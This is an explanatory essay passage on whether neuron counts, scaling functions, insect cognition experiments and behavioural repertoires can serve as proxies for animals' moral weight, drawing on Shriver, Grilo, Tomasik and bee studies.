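The argument with the most scientific support is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. Researchers disagree about how strongly neuron count is linked to intelligence. The amount of information a brain can process also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how much energy each cell has. Some of these factors favour small brains, and bees perform surprisingly sophisticated tasks with about a million neurons.

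The second link is more doubtful. Intelligence usually means something like the ability to reason abstractly or apply knowledge, and an animal could presumably get better at this without feeling anything more strongly. Most of us also reject the link among humans. As Peter Singer has pointed out, we don't discount a child's pain because the child would do worse than an adult on an intelligence test.

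A rule that makes moral weight strictly proportional to neuron count has a similar problem. The five women whose brains Lent's laboratory examined had, on average, 22% fewer neurons than the usual human figure, and nobody thinks their pain counted for 22% less. Defenders can say the rule applies only between species, but then they have to explain why differences in neuron count don't matter within a species.

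Intelligence might even reduce suffering. Someone having a tooth drilled can tell herself that it will be over in a minute, which a dog at the vet cannot do. But she may also have lain awake dreading the appointment, which the dog doesn't do. Shriver suggests that very simple animals might be unable to suffer, somewhat more complex ones might be able to suffer more, and the most intelligent might be able to soften some of their pain.

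Even if both links held, the conclusion might not follow, because two things that each correlate with a third don't always correlate with each other. If neuron count and moral weight each had a correlation of 0.6 with intelligence, on a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between them could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. If the two links are equally strong, both have to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation between neuron count and moral weight.

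### Richer evaluation

More neurons might also make experience richer. Shriver distinguishes two ways this could happen. Two people might enjoy a bowl of blueberries equally, even though one notices far more of the subtle differences in taste and texture. That person's experience has more sensory detail but is no more pleasant, so according to hedonism it is no better.

The other kind of richness concerns valence itself. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) call an animal's evaluations rich if they take many inputs into account at once and respond to small differences between them. A larger brain might allow finer evaluations. Whether finer evaluations widen the welfare range depends on a distinction that the philosopher Henry Shevlin drew in an unpublished draft.

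Suppose one animal can distinguish 10 levels of pain and another can distinguish 100. On Shevlin's compression account, the worst pain is equally bad for both, and the second animal's levels are closer together. On his expansion account, extra levels make the scale longer. If each level is the same size for both animals, the second animal's worst pain is ten times as bad as the first's.

The expansion account would connect neuron counts to welfare ranges, at least for neurons involved in evaluation. But the tenfold figure holds only if one step on the scale feels equally large to every animal, and no experiment has shown that it does. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer expansion to compression. On either account, finer evaluation helps an animal choose between two similar patches of food, even if its worst pain gets no worse.

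### Capacities that need a minimum number of neurons

Some capacities surely need a minimum number of neurons. To feel pain as we do, an animal probably needs to represent where its body is, register intensity and connect the pain to behaviour. One neuron could hardly do all of this. An animal with more neurons may therefore have more of the capacities that matter morally.

Shriver accepts that there must be minimums of this kind, but asks why we wouldn't test for the capacities directly. Researchers have proposed several that might indicate consciousness or moral status. They include reversal learning, in which an animal adjusts when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap, and trace conditioning, in which it links two events separated by a gap in time. If a bee passes such a test, its small brain is no reason to ignore the result.

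Neuron counts could still help us judge whether a species has a capacity when nobody has tested the species or the capacity is hard to test. But we would need to know roughly how many neurons each capacity requires, and nobody does. Small-brained animals have repeatedly passed tests that researchers once thought required large brains.

### Shriver's conclusion

In its summary of Shriver's report, Rethink Priorities advises against relying on neuron counts alone to estimate moral weight, but says they "cannot be dismissed entirely". Shriver recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about capacities relevant to welfare, though he admits that it is hard to decide how much each should contribute.

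He also thinks that using neuron counts would usually be better than leaving animals out altogether, as most economic analyses do. A weight of zero is closer to the truth than a neuron-based weight only if the neuron-based weight is more than twice the true one. A chicken's neuron-based weight is 1/390, so its true weight would have to be below 1/780 for zero to be closer. But almost any modest guess at a chicken's weight would also be better than zero under similar conditions, so this argument gives us no reason to prefer neuron counts to other nonzero weights.

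## Linear, power-law, logarithmic and threshold scaling

A weight of 1/390 for a chicken assumes that moral weight rises in direct proportion to neuron count, so it would take 3,900 chickens to match the ten people in Shriver's example. Shriver mentions that other scaling functions are possible. If weight rose with the square root of neuron count, a chicken's weight would be about 1/20, and 198 chickens would be enough. If weight rose with the square of neuron count, it would take about 1.5 million. The choice of function can matter much more than disputes about how many neurons an animal has.

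### The functions

A power law sets weight = (N ÷ N_human)^a, where N is the animal's neuron count, N_human is 86 billion and a is the scaling exponent. When a is 1, the function is linear, and doubling the neurons doubles the weight. When a is between 0 and 1, the function is concave, so each extra neuron adds less weight than the one before. When a is above 1, the function is convex, and each extra neuron adds more. An exponent of 0 gives every animal with neurons the same weight as a human.

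A logarithmic function sets weight = ln N ÷ ln N_human, so every doubling of neurons adds the same amount. A threshold function gives a weight of 0 below some count and 1 at or above it. An S-curve, such as weight = N² ÷ (N² + M²), rises gradually instead of jumping, and M is the count at which the weight reaches one half. The table uses 10 million neurons for both the threshold and M, purely for illustration.

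| Function | Roundworm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Flies equal to one mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| Power law, a = 0.188 | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0013 | 0.029 | 23 |
| Linear (a = 1) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 511 |
| Square (a = 2) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | about 261,000 |
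| Threshold at 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | no number |
| S-curve, M = 10 million | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.98 | about 5,100 |

A thousand flies have more total moral weight than one mouse in the first five rows and less in the last three. Under power-law scaling, the mouse has more weight when the exponent is above about 1.11, which is slightly steeper than linear.

The exponent also determines how much an error in the neuron count changes the moral weight. If the count for a fish species is ten times too low, a linear function makes its weight ten times too low. With an exponent of 0.188 the weight is too low by a factor of only 1.5, and with an exponent of 2 by a factor of 100.

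### What each function assumes about minds

The essay *On Moral Scaling Laws* describes views of the mind that would lead to several of these functions, without claiming that any of them is correct. Linear scaling follows if many small parts of a brain produce experience independently. In the essay's example, each minicolumn (a narrow column of cells in the cortex) produces its own bit of pleasure or pain, and the total is the sum over all of them. *Experience size* suggests, relatedly, that experiences can differ in size. Someone who has just lost an arm, and has no phantom sensations, seems to have a smaller field of bodily feeling than before. If a larger field of equally intense pain is worse, and larger brains produce larger fields, moral weight might rise in proportion to the tissue involved.

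Convex scaling follows if experience comes from interactions between parts of different kinds. Suppose every pairing of a minicolumn with a cluster of cells deeper in the brain adds to experience. A brain with twice as many of each has four times as many pairings, which gives an exponent of 2. If each interaction involved three kinds of part, the exponent would be 3. But in a very large brain, many possible interactions would never affect anything. If only those that occur count, the exponent is lower and need not be a whole number.

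A concave function could result if the parts of a larger brain are less active on average. For example, if a brain has 100 times as many parts and each is active a tenth as often, total activity is only ten times as large, as with a square root. The essay also considers the idea that different parts of a brain produce the same good, and that repeating a good adds nothing. This is harder to accept because the same principle would make two people's identical pleasures worth no more than one person's. The essay points out that in an infinite universe, where everyone has duplicates, it could reduce each individual's worth to zero.

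The steepest function in the essay is exponential. The argument for it begins with the idea that an animal could lose a random 3% of its minicolumns and still be a subject of experience. If so, perhaps each 97% of the brain is already a subject while the brain is whole. There are 161,700 ways to leave out three of 100 minicolumns and about 82 billion ways to leave out six of 200, so doubling the size of this brain would multiply the number of overlapping subjects by about 500,000. Under a function like this, a mouse's moral weight would be practically zero compared with a human's. The argument fails if the average weight of these subjects falls as fast as their number rises, and it depends on the disputed claim that overlapping parts of a brain can each have experiences.

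The logarithm is harder to justify. It would make sense if brains were built in layers, each combining the outputs of pairs of units in the layer below, and if weight depended on the number of layers. A human brain is about 36 doublings away from a single neuron and a roundworm about 8, which gives the worm its 0.23. But there is no particular reason to think welfare depends on layers this way. MacAskill once gave the logarithm of neural mass as his best guess, but soon noticed it fitted poorly with his intuitions about insects.

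The logarithm also has a technical flaw that power laws avoid, because its weights depend on the unit of counting. If we count neurons in groups of 100, every animal's count falls a hundredfold and the ratios between animals stay the same, so a power law gives the same weights. But the worm's logarithmic weight drops from 0.23 to 0.05. Anyone who uses a logarithm therefore has to explain why the single neuron is the right unit.

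A threshold fits the idea that some capacity needs a minimum number of neurons and that an animal either has it or doesn't. Shriver suggests that suffering might rise in a step somewhere in the middle range of brain sizes. He also notes that any observable response to pain has a maximum, so beyond some point additional active neurons could not make the response stronger. If the intensity of pain levels off in the same way, weight would follow an S-curve, staying low for tiny brains, rising quickly over some range and then flattening. But if the capacity is sentience itself, the threshold belongs in the probability of sentience. Because that probability is multiplied by the welfare range, including the threshold in both would count it twice.

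### Grilo's fitted exponent

We could also choose the exponent that best fits existing estimates, rather than starting from a picture of the mind. Vasco Grilo, who writes about animal welfare and charitable spending, does this in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*. He took the welfare ranges from Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* and the animals' neuron counts, both as fractions of the human value. He then fitted a straight line to their logarithms, requiring it to pass through the human point. The slope of the line, 0.188, is the exponent. The line explains 78.6% of the variance in the logarithms of the welfare ranges. On this line, an animal with ten times the welfare range of another has about 209,000 times as many neurons.

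The fit is a convenient summary of Fischer's ranges and gives a quick estimate for species the book leaves out, but it is much weaker evidence that welfare follows a power law. The ranges are estimates based partly on neuron count, so some agreement is to be expected. Animals with more neurons may also score higher on the other proxies, in which case a close fit would not show that neurons were responsible for the differences between species. Other functions with a similar shape might fit the same few species about as well.

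The ranges already include a discount for the probability of sentience, so multiplying the fitted weights by that probability again makes them too low. Suppose the fly's 0.08 includes a 40% chance of sentience. Its range if sentient would then be 0.2, and applying the 40% again would wrongly reduce its expected weight from 0.08 to 0.032. If animals with fewer neurons are also less likely to be sentient, some of the slope comes from the discount, and the exponent for the welfare range without the discount should be below 0.188.

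The curve is also unreliable for very small nervous systems. It gives a roundworm a weight of 0.026. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Laura Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, gives the worm a median welfare range of 0.004, less than a sixth as much. Duffy's figure is not discounted for the probability of sentience, so making the two comparable would widen the gap. Grilo's own best guess for the exponent is 0.5, which gives the worm a weight of about 0.00006.

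### Whole populations

By MacAskill's figures, linear weighting favours humans over farmed animals but not over wild fish. Grilo's table gives similar results. Its rows add up to 1.87% as many neurons in farmed animals as in humanity, and about 14 times as many in wild fish as in humanity. His summary mistakenly gives the farmed animal figure as 1.87 times.

The totals for soil animals are larger still. Grilo estimates that soil contains about 490 quintillion nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*. He gives each of them 240 neurons, which makes their total neuron count about 169 times humanity's. The 240 is a chatbot's guess, but nematodes would match humanity's total with only one and a half neurons each. Adding ants, termites, springtails and mites brings the total for soil animals to 253 times humanity's.

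Even a linear function could therefore give most of the world's moral weight to worms. Someone who applies it only to sentient animals can avoid this by giving nematodes less than a 0.6% chance of sentience. That is much harder with a square root, which puts the nematodes' total at about 3 million times humanity's before any discount for doubt about their sentience. Grilo calculates that soil animals account for more welfare than humans, in absolute terms, for any exponent up to 1.24, and for less from 1.25. His calculation uses a guess that the average soil animal has a mildly bad life, but he is very unsure whether their lives are good or bad. A large total also doesn't show that anyone can help these animals cheaply.

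Grilo has run the same kind of calculation with metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses each second at rest, adjusted to a common temperature. He reasons that producing welfare takes energy, and that an organism using more energy has more capacity to process information. A chicken uses 7.2% as much energy as a human but has only 0.26% as many neurons, so metabolic rate gives chickens much more weight than neuron count does when both are applied linearly. A cow uses 307 watts to a human's 83, so in proportion to metabolic rate it would count for nearly four people. Most of us would take that as a sign that the proxy measures body size more than anything to do with feeling.

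Metabolic rate also gives weight to organisms without neurons. A tree uses about 8 watts and would count for about a tenth of a person. But metabolic rate may be linked to welfare only because animals that use more energy tend to have more neurons, in which case the link would not be evidence about trees. Grilo accepts that this objection may be right.

### Splitting and merging brains

Another way to test a function is to see what it implies when the same neurons are divided differently. A human has as many neurons as about 1,211 mice. Under a linear function, the mice together have the same weight as the human. Under a square root they have the weight of 35 humans, under Grilo's exponent 319, and under the logarithm 870. Someone who accepts a concave function should therefore prefer to divide a fixed supply of neurons among many small brains rather than a few large ones.

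In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, Tomasik gives a case where this seems right. A mad scientist moves half of someone's brain into a dead body and rewires both halves, so that two people can live, though less capably than the original. Tomasik suspects that most people would give the two more moral concern than the original person, though perhaps not twice as much. If they deserved one and a half times as much, the exponent would be about 0.42. But our reaction may have little to do with neurons, because the operation creates two people with separate friends, plans and futures. A mouse with half a brain might not prompt the same judgment.

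On the other side, Tomasik suggests that someone who values art for its own sake would find it odd if cutting a large, detailed painting into four pieces quadrupled its value. This counts strongly against constant weighting, under which each piece would keep the value of the whole. Square-root weighting is less extreme but would still double the total.

He also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an insulator splits every wire of a digital brain lengthwise into two thinner wires carrying the same signals. Nothing important seems to have changed, so perhaps the total amount of experience is the same. Each of the two resulting brains would then have half of it, which suggests that experience is proportional to size. Bostrom rejects this conclusion and thinks the insulator creates a second mind, because a change in one half would no longer affect the other.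 Even if he is wrong, the case does not support counting neurons, because each half has thinner wires but as many working components as the original.

With a convex function, merging brains instead increases total weight. If weight rises with the square of neuron count, joining two equal brains into one doubles their total weight. *On Moral Scaling Laws* argues that, under such a function, the best future would turn nearly all accessible matter into a single enormous mind.

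Linear scaling is the only power law under which neither splitting nor merging changes the total, which is an advantage when it is unclear how many minds there are. Surgeons sometimes disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the other hemisphere can often control the body well. In the essay's thought experiment, a surgeon gradually separates two healthy hemispheres, which raises the question of when one subject becomes two. At that moment, the total weight jumps from 1 to 1.41 under a square root and falls to one half under a square, while under a linear function it remains 1 throughout. If one subject becomes two when the surgeon cuts the last fibre, then under the square root or the square, cutting that single fibre causes the entire change in weight.

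But a linear function would give the 86 billion neurons of a human brain the moral weight of a person even if each were kept alive in its own dish. This is a serious problem for linear scaling, because most people think that taking a brain apart this way would destroy whatever made it matter. A defender can say that the function applies only to working brains, but must then specify how much of a brain is enough, which brings back a threshold.

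### One neuron and the threshold

A threshold at 10 million gives no weight to a fish with 9,999,999 neurons and full weight to a fish with one more. The young tilapia that Teles and colleagues raised had neuron counts on both sides of such a threshold, so some would count as much as a person and others not at all. The S-curve in the table avoids the sudden jump but still gives these fish weights from 0.003 to 0.73.

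Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the problem. Suppose we assign equal probability to thresholds of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million neurons. A fish with 5 million neurons then has an expected weight of one third, and a mouse has two thirds. As we add more possible thresholds, the steps become smaller and the expected weight approaches an S-curve. One more neuron then hardly changes our estimate, though it would still be decisive at the true threshold.

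### Fractional weights and unequal human brains

The functions so far multiply an animal's welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider weights that instead make an animal count as a fraction of an individual. The difference matters for theories such as average utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better if its average welfare is higher. Suppose the world contains one person with a welfare of 10 and 100 mice with a welfare of 1 each. The average is 110 ÷ 101, or about 1.1. If each mouse counts as a hundredth of an individual, the mice add 1 to the total welfare and 1 to the population, and the average becomes 11 ÷ 2, or 5.5.

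Tarsney and Thomas argue that if a huge number of individuals exist whatever we do, average utilitarianism behaves much like theories that add up welfare. Past animals are one source of such numbers. Tarsney and Thomas argue that giving these animals fractional weights would not avoid the conclusion, because there have been so many of them. They assume that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time in the last 66 million years, which comes to 6.6 × 10¹⁸ years of life. They treat every mammal as a mouse and give it 1/2,875 of a human's weight, based on an estimate of cortical neurons. Dividing the weighted total by a human lifespan of 100 years gives the equivalent of 2.3 × 10¹³ people, about 3,000 times the number alive today.

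The result depends on linear weighting. If we square the fraction for each mouse, the same calculation gives about 8 billion, roughly the present human population. A concave function would make the weighted number of past animals larger than Tarsney and Thomas's figure.

They also find it hard to imagine a plausible principle that would reduce the weight of animals without reducing the weight of some humans. The size of the reduction depends on the function. If someone with 86 billion neurons has a weight of 1, a woman with the average of 67 billion from Lent's study would have a weight of 0.61 under a square, 0.78 under a linear function, 0.88 under a square root, 0.95 with Grilo's exponent and 0.99 under a logarithm.

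Tomasik describes one defence of such functions. On this view, we should keep treating all people as equals as a practical rule, even if their weights differ slightly, because claims that some humans are superior have caused immense suffering and the differences between human brains are small anyway. This defence will not satisfy anyone who thinks that people really do matter equally.

An S-curve can give humans nearly equal weights while giving small animals little weight. If M is 1 billion neurons, a mouse has a weight of 0.005, and the weights for 67 billion and 86 billion neurons differ by less than 0.01%. But we would be choosing M because it gives the answers we already wanted. No independent evidence supports setting M at 1 billion rather than 10 million, which would make a mouse count for almost as much as a person.

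## What insects do with small brains

A honeybee has about a million neurons, so if moral weight is proportional to neuron count, a bee has 1/86,000 of a human's moral weight and 1/71 of a mouse's. Yet bees pass tests that many psychologists thought only animals with far larger brains would pass. Rethink Priorities takes such behaviour into account and gives bees a welfare range thousands of times higher than 1/86,000 of a human's.

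These results are the basis of a common argument against neuron counts. If a million neurons are enough for abilities that seemed to need billions, the count is a poor guide to mental capacity, and so to any moral weight based on capacity. The argument does not apply to the view that neurons add to feeling directly, whether or not they make an animal cleverer.

### Experiments with bees

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes a 2001 experiment in which Martin Giurfa and his colleagues tested whether honeybees can learn the relation "same". A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow arm. The arm that matched the sample held sugar solution. The sample was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, so a bee that always flew to blue would often be wrong.

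After 60 trials, the researchers replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal stripes, which these bees had not seen in training. The bees tended to choose the stripes that matched the sample. Bees trained on stripes did the same with colours, and others transferred the rule between smells and colours. Bees could also learn the opposite rule, choosing the arm that differed from the sample. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bees were right about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The tests with new patterns offered no reward, so the bees could not have learned the answers from the tests themselves.

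Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, trained one group of bees to fly to whichever of two images had fewer shapes, and another group to fly to whichever had more. Each group had only ten bees, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The training images had one to six shapes, and bees got sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The researchers then added a blank image. Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals* reports that, in tests without rewards, bees trained to prefer fewer shapes chose the blank over a single shape 63% of the time. This suggests they placed "nothing" below one, though 63% is not far above chance.

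Rolling a ball to a target is further from anything a bee does when it feeds. Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, taught bumblebees that sugar appeared when a ball was in a particular place, then moved the ball away. Some bees watched a trained bee or a model bee roll it back, some watched the ball move as a hidden magnet pulled it, and some saw no demonstration. Milius (2017), in *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, reports that ten bees that had watched a trained bee three times succeeded in almost every trial, while only a few bees found the solution on their own.

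Most of the successful bees also improved on what they had seen. They ignored the ball that the trained bee had used and rolled one that was closer to the target, even if it was a different colour, so they can't have been copying the trained bee's exact movements. But the biologist Dave Goulson told Milius that bumblebees already drag nesting material while walking backwards, so the movement was less foreign to them than it looks. Bennett Galef, who studies social learning, still found it puzzling how the bees had solved the problem.

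Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box that took two steps to open. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, without a reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover the sugar. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. Bees that the researchers trained by hand needed about two days and a temporary reward under the blue tab to learn. The researchers then paired each of 15 untrained bees with a trained one. Five of the untrained bees learned to open the box after at most 13 hours of shared sessions, without ever getting a reward for the first step.

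The five learners may not have understood the box. All of them had watched bees that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing brought the first step close enough to the reward for a bee to connect them, and that a bee following just behind would make the same movement without imitating it. With so few bees, the pattern could also be due to chance. If technique made no difference, all five learners would be among the ten bees with squeezing demonstrators about 8% of the time.

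In a June 2026 study, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues gave bumblebees a version of the test in which a chimpanzee moves a box to reach a hanging banana. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, the bees first learned that a blue artificial flower meant a reward. The researchers then put the flower out of reach on the ceiling of a clear arena, and the bees rolled a ball underneath it and climbed up. Nobody had trained them to do this, although KEYT reports that they had encountered the separate elements of the task before.

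One simple explanation is that a bee pushes a ball towards anything blue it can see. In a further test, the bees could see the flower only by going around a barrier, and the ball was in a different part of the arena. Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) reports that about 80% of a new group still rolled the ball to the right place. *Make a beeline for it* (2026) notes that most successful bees did not try the wrong place first, which makes trial and error unlikely. Some bees rolled the ball even when there was no reward, so they may tend to roll balls anyway. Others reached the reward without solving the problem, according to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*.

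### How small circuits could do this

In a 2009 review, *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that abilities such as counting may need very few neurons, and that much of a large brain consists of the same circuits repeated many times. They also pointed out that small brains use more energy for their weight, which lets them do more computation with the same amount of tissue. In a passage that Shriver quotes, they accept that a brain's computing power depends primarily on how many neurons and connections it has, but they argue that many impressive behaviours don't need much of that power.

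Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, tested this idea on counting. Bees don't seem to take in a whole pattern at a glance. They fly over the shapes one at a time, so close that they see a patch only about two centimetres wide. Counting shapes then becomes a matter of keeping track of how often the view changes between light and dark, which a simulated network can do with four neurons:

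- The first neuron responds whenever the brightness changes.
- The second receives a strong signal from the first and feeds back to itself, so it stays close to its maximum after any recent change.
- The third receives a weak signal from the first and also feeds back to itself, so its activity builds up gradually with each change.
- The fourth adds the second neuron's activity and subtracts the third's, so its activity falls as the bee passes over more shapes.

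Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second neuron stays at 1 during the flight and each shape adds 0.2 to the third. The fourth neuron is then at 0.8 after one shape, 0.6 after two and 0.2 after four. A bee looking for fewer shapes only has to land when the fourth neuron's value is high, without comparing two images or knowing what a number is. In the simulations, a blank image gave the highest value, so the network ranked zero below the other numbers without having a concept of zero. It did better than the real bees, which failed to choose zero over two.

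The four neurons are much simpler than real ones. Vasas and Chittka expect a living brain to need perhaps ten times as many for the memory, because real neurons are noisy. They also had to assume a flight path for the zero experiment, since Howard's team had not recorded one. The network depends on the bee visiting each shape only once, which requires some memory of where it has been that the four neurons don't supply.

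Cope and colleagues built a larger model to explain how bees learn "same" and "different". They based it on the mushroom bodies, the structures that insects use for learning. It has 144 input neurons, 5,000 Kenyon cells (the main type of neuron in the mushroom bodies), eight output neurons and six inhibitory neurons. In total, the model has about half a percent as many neurons as a honeybee's brain.

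Kenyon cells respond less strongly to something the bee has just encountered, and the model relies on this. When a simulated bee sees blue at the entrance and then blue again in one arm, the cells for blue are 30% less active the second time. The six inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells and fire only if the total is high, so they fire for a new colour and stay silent for a repeated one. Their firing makes the bee less likely to enter the arm. If the bee enters an arm with a new colour and finds no sugar, this effect gets stronger, and the bee gradually learns to choose the colour that matches. If it finds sugar there, the effect gets weaker and it learns to choose the colour that differs.

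The inhibitory neurons respond to the cells' total activity, not to which cells are active, so the rule works as well for stripes as for colours. When Cope and colleagues prevented these connections from changing, the model could no longer apply what it had learned to new patterns. When the connections could change, it learned about as slowly as real bees and made about as many mistakes. Because the researchers had set the inhibitory neurons' threshold so that only new patterns would trigger them, the model shows that such a circuit could do the task, but not that bees do it this way.

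### Clever insects or easy tests

These models can support opposite conclusions. If bees do grasp sameness and number, the models show how few neurons that takes, and neuron counts seriously underrate bees. But an animal may be able to pass the tests without grasping either concept. Passing would then tell us little about the capacities that might matter morally, and neuron counts could still be a reasonable guide to capacities the tests don't measure.

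Giurfa defends the first conclusion. Bees meet the standard that researchers use for concept learning in vertebrates, and he argues that simple associations can't explain how they handle patterns they have never seen. Some critics suggest that a bee matching colours is just showing its usual loyalty to one kind of flower. He replies that this loyalty depends on reward, which the sample in the maze doesn't offer, and that it would never lead a bee to choose the colour that differs. His reply answers these critics, but it doesn't rule out something like Cope's model, which handles new patterns and learns both rules. Giurfa welcomes the model as a sign that a simple circuit can be enough for a concept, so the disagreement is partly about what we should call a concept.

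For moral weight, what we call the ability to put zero before one matters less than whether it is a sign of anything else. Few people would give moral weight to four simulated neurons just because they can do this. If a bee deserves more weight than its neuron count suggests, the reason must be something other than this ability.

But if a bee can pass a test with a trick, so might an animal with a large brain, such as a monkey. Vasas and Chittka point out that nobody has studied how other animals look over a set of objects when they count. Someone who dismisses the bee's result therefore can't treat the same result in a monkey as proof of a richer mind. We would have to find out how each animal does the task, rather than only compare their scores.

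Researchers who watched bees closely have sometimes found them using a shortcut. In one task, bees learned to choose images in which one shape was above or below another. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* found that they could succeed by checking only which shape was at the bottom. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* found that bees trained for long enough replaced a rule about relations with the simpler habit of repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing one that hadn't.

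The strongest reply to these models is that bees do all of this with one brain. Each model covers a narrow range of tasks, and neither covers anything like moving a ball under a flower that is out of sight. A bumblebee can find its way home and learn to match stimuli, roll balls and open boxes. Barron (2026), in *Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees*, reports that bumblebees also recognise a rhythm when it is faster or slower, or when they meet it through a different sense. The more tasks bees can do, the less believable it is that they use a separate shortcut for each, although a million neurons leave room for many small circuits.

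The four-neuron network can pick the smallest or largest number of shapes but not the middle one of three, so Vasas and Chittka predict that bees will fail to pick the middle number. They also predict that bees will underestimate the number if something delays them partway through, because the memory fades. A bee that reliably chose the middle number would be good evidence against the idea that a circuit this simple explains bee counting. For now, simple circuits are a fairly convincing explanation of how bees judge number and sameness, but a much less convincing one of the 2026 ball experiment.

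### What larger brains add

Small circuits can do a lot, but Chittka and Niven argued that the extra neurons in larger brains let animals store more, perceive in finer detail and process more things at once.

The bees' limits fit this answer. According to Giurfa, a honeybee remembers the sample in the maze for only about five seconds, while Cope and colleagues note that capuchin monkeys can match after a delay of any length. When bees had to match images by the number of shapes, they began to fail at four. Limited memory storage is a likely reason, since the memory of a looping circuit depends on its size and noise. Bees also have to inspect shapes one by one, whereas a person can see three dots at once.

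But animals with more neurons don't always do better on a test. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* found that bees could match objects by their relative position even when the two layouts were aligned differently, which earlier studies had not found in great apes. The tasks were not identical, and the researchers could not control what the wild bees had already learned, so this hardly shows that bees reason better than apes. The result illustrates how little we can infer from a single test about how two species rank overall.

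None of these advantages clearly makes feelings more intense. A longer memory allows more dread, and finer perception adds detail, but neither necessarily makes a burn hurt more. An animal that processes more at once might notice a burn and a predator together, but the predator could distract it from the burn.

Repeating a circuit can make a signal more accurate without making it stronger. Suppose one neuron signals how bad an injury is, with some random error. If a brain averages the signals of 100 such neurons and their errors are independent, the typical error falls to a tenth, but the average signal is no larger. If the strength of pain depends on that average, pain in a brain with 100 of these neurons instead of one would reflect the severity of the injury more accurately but would be no stronger.

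This won't persuade someone who thinks each part of a brain produces its own share of feeling, which is the view behind linear scaling. The bee experiments can't settle the matter, because a bee's skill with a ball shows what it can work out, not how much anything hurts. Some researchers have looked for signs of pain in insects directly, by watching how they respond to injury.

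## Behavioural repertoire and flexibility

Most people take a dog licking its burnt paw as evidence that it feels pain. To serve as a proxy for moral weight, behaviour would also have to indicate how much the dog can feel compared with a human or a cricket. The case for using behaviour this way depends on what good and bad feelings are for. Rethink Priorities started from three theories of their function when it chose which traits to look for in farmed animals. Feelings might tell an animal how its situation affects its survival and reproduction, give it a common scale for comparing things as different as food and warmth, or help it learn what to repeat and what to avoid.

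If any of these theories is right, an animal that makes more complicated decisions may need more kinds of feeling, or more finely graded ones. A rat deciding whether a sweet drink is worth a cold walk has more to weigh than a tick waiting for the smell of a passing mammal. But the rat may not need stronger feelings than the tick, and under hedonism an animal's welfare range depends largely on how strong its feelings can get.

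### Counting behaviours

The simplest behavioural proxy is the number of distinct behaviours in a species' ethogram, the catalogue biologists compile of what it does. The counts usually quoted are 59 for the honeybee, 22 for the moose and 123 for the bottlenose dolphin. They fit the suggestion in Chittka and Niven's *Are bigger brains better?* (2009) that brain size may have less to do with an animal's repertoire than people assume. But if moral weight were proportional to these counts, a honeybee would have more than twice the moral weight of a moose.

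Few people would accept moral weights based only on the number of behaviours listed for each species, and the lists are too arbitrary to support them. One observer might list "grooming" once, while another lists grooming of the antennae, eyes, legs and wings separately, which gives the same insect three more behaviours. The entry "feeds" might cover a single fixed movement in one species and dozens of skilled choices between plants in another. Observers who watch for longer also record more rare behaviours.

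The counts may still contain some information. Changizi (2010), in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment*, describes collecting ethograms from the mid-twentieth century and finding that, across mammals, the number of behaviours correlated strongly with brain size relative to body size, but not with absolute brain size. Purely arbitrary lists would probably not produce this pattern unless observers had watched the relatively large-brained species more closely. A weight based on repertoire could therefore rank mammals quite differently from one based on neuron counts.

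### Reversals and trade-offs

Flexibility is a different measure from repertoire size, because an animal with few behaviours might still choose between them well. In a reversal-learning test, yellow flowers hold sugar and blue ones don't, and then the experimenter swaps which colour holds sugar. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, an animal can relearn the task after every swap, or it can learn that swaps happen and change its behaviour faster each time, as some insects do.

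In reversal learning, an animal learns which option is rewarded, then has to switch when the reward moves to the other option. Animals differ in how quickly they switch, so the test could be used as a scale, but a high score is not good evidence of a rich emotional life. With only two options, an animal that repeats whatever was last rewarded and changes after a failure makes just one mistake per swap, and a few lines of computer code could do the same.

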